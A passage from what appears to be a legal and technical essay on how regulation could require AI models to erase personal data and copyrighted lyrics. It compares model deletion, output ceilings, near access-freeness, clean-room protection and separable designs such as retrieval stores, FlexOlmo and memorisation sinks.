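> *Illustration 3.* A developer that trained a model on data it obtained or used unlawfully must delete that model, and every model it derived from that model, within 60 days.

This would turn the approach of the FTC's orders into a general rule, so one unlawfully shared record about Lindqvist could force the developer to delete the whole model. If the developer took the lyric from a pirate site, the rights holder could have the model deleted even if the model has never reproduced a line.

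Any developer can delete a model. The dispute is about where the data came from, which gives a dishonest developer a reason to keep no records. The clause would need a duty to keep records and a presumption against a developer that has none. An inspector can confirm that the model is no longer on the developer's servers, but can't prove that no copy exists elsewhere. The developer might also train a replacement on the old model's answers before the deadline, so the definition of "derived" has to include models trained that way.

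Most of the harm falls on people who did nothing wrong, such as customers who built products on the model. A threshold, such as deliberate misconduct or a large share of unlawful data, would limit the clause to serious cases. The clause would then work as a penalty and a deterrent, but Lindqvist would rarely benefit from it.

### Setting a ceiling on an output

> *Illustration 4.* With all output filters switched off, the model must not produce the stated content in more than one in 10,000 answers. An independent tester must check this with the regulator's current test, using questions that the developer has not seen.

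For Lindqvist, the stated content would be the fact that this particular former bookbinder went bankrupt, in any wording. For the lyric, it could be any nearly exact run of 50 tokens. The clause needs no list of pages, and it suits the functional test that Lemley and Cooper expect courts to use for copies in models. Anyone who can change the parameters can try to comply, including a company that downloaded the model. For 95% confidence, the tester would need about 30,000 answers, none containing the stated content. For the lyric, the tester could instead calculate the probabilities directly.

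Even with the filters off, a model may have been trained to refuse questions about the bookbinder, so the test should include questions that describe her without naming her, and questions about the dentist of the same name. A model might also reproduce the lyric with every sixth word changed and stay below the limit on runs of exactly matching words.

A single ceiling is also too strict for leading questions that already mention the bankruptcy, and too loose for a long lyric, which a model would produce by accident far less often than one time in 10,000. The ceiling could instead depend on how often a model without the information would give the same output.

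### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, proposed such a comparison for copyright. For each protected work C, they imagine a *safe* model that had no access to C in training. In the strict version of their definition, a model p is *k-near access-free* if this holds for every protected work C, prompt x and output y:

p(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏ · safe_C(y | x)

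Adding up all outputs that are substantially similar to C gives the same limit on the chance of copying it. If the safe model would write the chorus by accident with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, then with k = 20 the real model's probability is at most 2⁻⁸⁰, or about one in 10²⁴. If a user pastes in the whole lyric and asks the model to repeat it, the inequality permits this because the safe model would repeat it too.

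To build such a model, a developer can split the training data so that each work is in only one half, train the models q₁ and q₂ on the halves, and combine them:

p(y | x) = min{q₁(y | x), q₂(y | x)} / Z(x)

Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If q₁ has memorised the chorus and gives it a probability of 0.5, while q₂ gives it 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the combined model uses the smaller number. For a given prompt, k is at most log₂(1/Z(x)). If the two models' predictions overlap by half, Z(x) is 0.5 and k is at most 1, so the combined model is at most twice as likely to copy as the safe model.

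Vyas and colleagues tested a related method on a small image generator whose training data included many copies of two pictures. Neither picture appeared among 2,000 generated images, and the method rejected only 3.5% of the generator's output.

The lyric is harder, because it is on 501 pages. If a work may appear in m items, the general version of the method needs m + 1 parts to ensure that at least one part doesn't contain it. The lyric would therefore need 502 parts, unless someone finds all the pages and puts them together. The method also doesn't erase anything. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting model may contain a full description of its training data, so the model could still be a copy under the Munich court's approach.

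"On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models" doesn't offer its definition as a privacy guarantee. A few bits are too little to reproduce a song, but they can reveal a yes-or-no fact like Lindqvist's bankruptcy. Setting k = 3 lets the real model be up to 2³ = 8 times as likely as the safe model to give a particular answer, so if the safe model would guess "yes" 5% of the time, the real model may say it up to 40% of the time.

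### Objections from law and mathematics

Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* that both near access-freeness and differential privacy are too strict for copyright in some ways and too lenient in others. Both criteria are too strict because copyright lets later authors use ideas, facts, works whose protection has expired, and sometimes protected expression. For example, the rap group 2 Live Crew successfully defended its parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman" before the US Supreme Court. A model that has never encountered the original song is very unlikely to write that parody, so the inequality would suppress it.

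Elkin-Koren and colleagues show that letting the safe model for that song learn from it and produce only lawful parodies isn't enough, because the real model must also stay close to the safe models for all other works. If any of those models has not learned from the song, it gives the parody almost no probability, and the real model must do the same.

The definitions are too lenient when the protected expression reaches the model through another work. Andy Warhol based 16 pictures on Lynn Goldsmith's photograph of the singer Prince. A model trained on Warhol's pictures could reproduce Goldsmith's expression even if the photograph was never in its training data. Fan posts can expose a model to the lyric in the same way. This objection is easier to meet in theory, since the safe model could be trained without any derived works, but someone would have to find them all.

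In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Cohen (2025) proves that near access-free models can still enable word-for-word copying. One proof uses the combination of q₁ and q₂. Suppose q₁ always answers a description of the song's ideas with the lyric, while q₂ gives the lyric a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The smaller of the two values is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ for the lyric and zero for everything else. Dividing by Z(x) then raises the lyric's probability to 1. The theorem still holds, but k is 100 for this prompt, so it gives no useful guarantee.

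The other proof keeps k small for every prompt. With k = 0.1, a model may answer "1" with a probability of up to 0.536 when the safe model's probability is 0.5. A user who repeats the question often enough can tell which answer is more likely and so learn one bit of the training data. Other prompts reveal the other bits. The models in the proof are artificial, and Cohen accepts that the definition may give useful protection in practice. But Li, Shen and Kawaguchi attacked an image generator and raised the chance of copying a target picture from 0.40% on one attempt to 13.64% over repeated attempts. Their version of the protection differed from the original, however.

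Cohen proposes a definition that concentrates on the user. Imagine a "clean room" in which the user works with a model trained without a given work or anything derived from it. The user is *β-blameless* if they would copy with a probability of at most β there. A training method gives *clean-room protection* if such a user copies with a probability of at most κ when using the real model. Differential privacy provides this protection if the dataset is *golden*, meaning that at most one item in it derives from any protected work:

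κ = (e^ε · N + 1) · β + N · δ

N is the number of protected works that the dataset gives access to. With 20,000 works, ε = 2 and a negligible δ, the risk is up to 15% for a user with β = one in a million and about 0.015% for a user with β = one in a billion. Cohen guesses that a careful person can achieve a β in this range, but nobody can check it.

The lyric appears on 501 pages, so it fails the golden condition by a wide margin. Cohen thinks a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items is feasible, which could be enough for fine-tuning, but calls it hopeless to build one large enough to train a general model from scratch. The most practical part of the proposal would make the model's provider pay for infringement if the copied work appeared too often in the training data. Experts for both sides can examine the data and count how often it appeared. The rule would compensate the rights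 holder and encourage developers to remove duplicates, but it wouldn't remove the lyric from the model.

### Designs that keep data separable

Erasure is easier if the developer plans for it before training, as with SISA. The simplest design is a *retrieval store*, a searchable collection of documents outside the model. Software finds relevant passages for each question and adds them to the prompt. Deleting an article about Lindqvist from the store is much like deleting her row in the shop's database. But if the model was also trained on the article, it may still contain information about the bankruptcy.

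FlexOlmo (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) is a language model with a removable module for each data source. Each data owner starts from the same public model, freezes it, and trains additional feed-forward parts on their own data. A *router* selects which modules process each token. Deleting an owner's module and its router entry withdraws that owner's data.

When the researchers removed the news module, the model got worse at writing news and stayed about the same on unrelated tasks. Training modules separately lowers quality somewhat. A version with four sources scored 47.8 on average, while a model trained jointly on the same data with about twice the computation scored 51.5. The guarantee covers only the module's own data, so the bankruptcy can remain in the public part or in another owner's module. Modules can also leak their training data while they are in use. Shi and colleagues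 extracted 0.7% of a sample of mathematical documents with the mathematics module in place, compared with 0.1% from the public model, which had not been trained on them. They recommend differential privacy for owners with sensitive data.

Another design confines what a model learns about a chosen subject to parameters that the developer can later set to zero. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserve some attention heads and feed-forward neurons for the subject. Examples labelled as about the subject can change only the reserved parameters. They turn these parameters off when training on text labelled as unrelated, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. Unlabelled text can change any parameter, but unlabelled examples of the subject mostly change the reserved ones. Labelling mistakes therefore do less harm than they would with data filtering.

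The researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. The model needed 6% more computation to reach the same general ability. Restoring the knowledge took 92 million tokens of further training on biology, compared with 13 million after removal with RMU. This is good evidence that the knowledge was mostly gone, but the model was very small and biology is a very broad subject. The method would not work for individuals, because developers could not reserve parameters for every person who might later object.

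*Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) uses a much smaller unit, a single repeated text. Each text has an identifier that switches on its own set of neurons whenever the text appears in training. Other texts don't overwrite those neurons, so the memory of the text collects there, while shared neurons learn general language. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, switching off these text-specific neurons removed more than half of the advantage that repeated texts had over new ones, without reducing general performance.

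The remaining advantage might still be enough for extraction. The method also needs to recognise a text each time it appears, though in smaller tests it tolerated errors in up to about 10% of the identifiers. Ghosal and colleagues explain that removal after ordinary training is so difficult because the models they studied memorised natural text with parts that they also used for general language. Random strings were much easier to remove, but a song lyric is closer to natural text.

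| Design | What a developer can remove | Lindqvist | The lyric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval store | One document | Each article that someone finds | The licensed page, and each other page that someone finds |
| FlexOlmo | Everything from one data owner | The shop's whole customer file, or one newspaper's archive | The licensed site's whole catalogue, while fan posts stay elsewhere |
| Reserved parameters for a subject | A subject chosen before training | Perhaps all personal bankruptcies, including those of public figures | Perhaps all song lyrics, including those in the public domain |
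| Memorisation sinks | One repeated text | Little, because the articles use different words | The closest match, if the identifier also covers misquoted copies |

### Legal terms or technical units?

There is a good case for keeping these technical details out of the statute. The GDPR's recitals say that protection should be technologically neutral, so that nobody can avoid it by changing techniques. A law written for database rows would have missed AI models, and naming parameters instead would leave out retrieval stores. Specific numbers go out of date even faster. A statute that adopted the extraction test with 50-token prompts would have missed most of the text from *Beloved* that Llama 3.1 70B stores. A developer that knows the exact test can also prepare the model for it.

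Elkin-Koren and colleagues make a related argument about rules, such as a speed limit, and standards, such as a duty to drive carefully. Copyright relies on standards such as fair use. They don't think a yes-or-no computation can replace these standards and would rather use computers to make them less vague, for instance by measuring how common an element of a work is in a large collection. If a line of the chorus appears in thousands of earlier songs, it is probably not very original.

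A duty can't be enforced if nobody can test whether it has been met. Article 17 of the GDPR has applied since 2018, but the proceedings against OpenAI have still not settled whether blocking an answer counts as erasure, partly because of the vague wording and partly because of a dispute over jurisdiction. An engineer who has to erase data "without undue delay" can't tell from those words whether a filter is enough, and a company that prefers the cheapest interpretation has little reason to ask for clarification.

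The law could combine the two approaches. The statute would set the goal that, after erasure, nobody can obtain the information or the protected expression from the model by means reasonably likely to be used. A regulator would publish the test, including its prompts, attacks, controls and thresholds, and a date for its next revision. The EU's AI Act already does something similar for high-risk systems. A system that follows an official technical standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

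For erasure, this presumption should be easy to rebut. Suppose the developer passes the current test, and Lindqvist then finds a neutral question that brings up her bankruptcy. The developer should have to correct the model but might avoid a fine, since it did what the regulator asked. Revised tests should also apply to models already in use, or an old model could keep its pass indefinitely.

Developers could dominate the drafting of the tests because they know the most about their models, and a regulator with few engineers might revise the tests too slowly. Newatia and colleagues argue that lawmakers can't demand what is technically impossible, and hope that better methods will allow stricter deadlines. If the goal stays fixed, a regulator could tighten the test as methods improve without waiting for a new statute. The regulator could start with Illustration 1, which inspectors can already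 check, and add Illustration 4 for people who show that a model still reveals their data. For copyright, a technical test could resolve only the clear cases, and a court would have to decide the rest.
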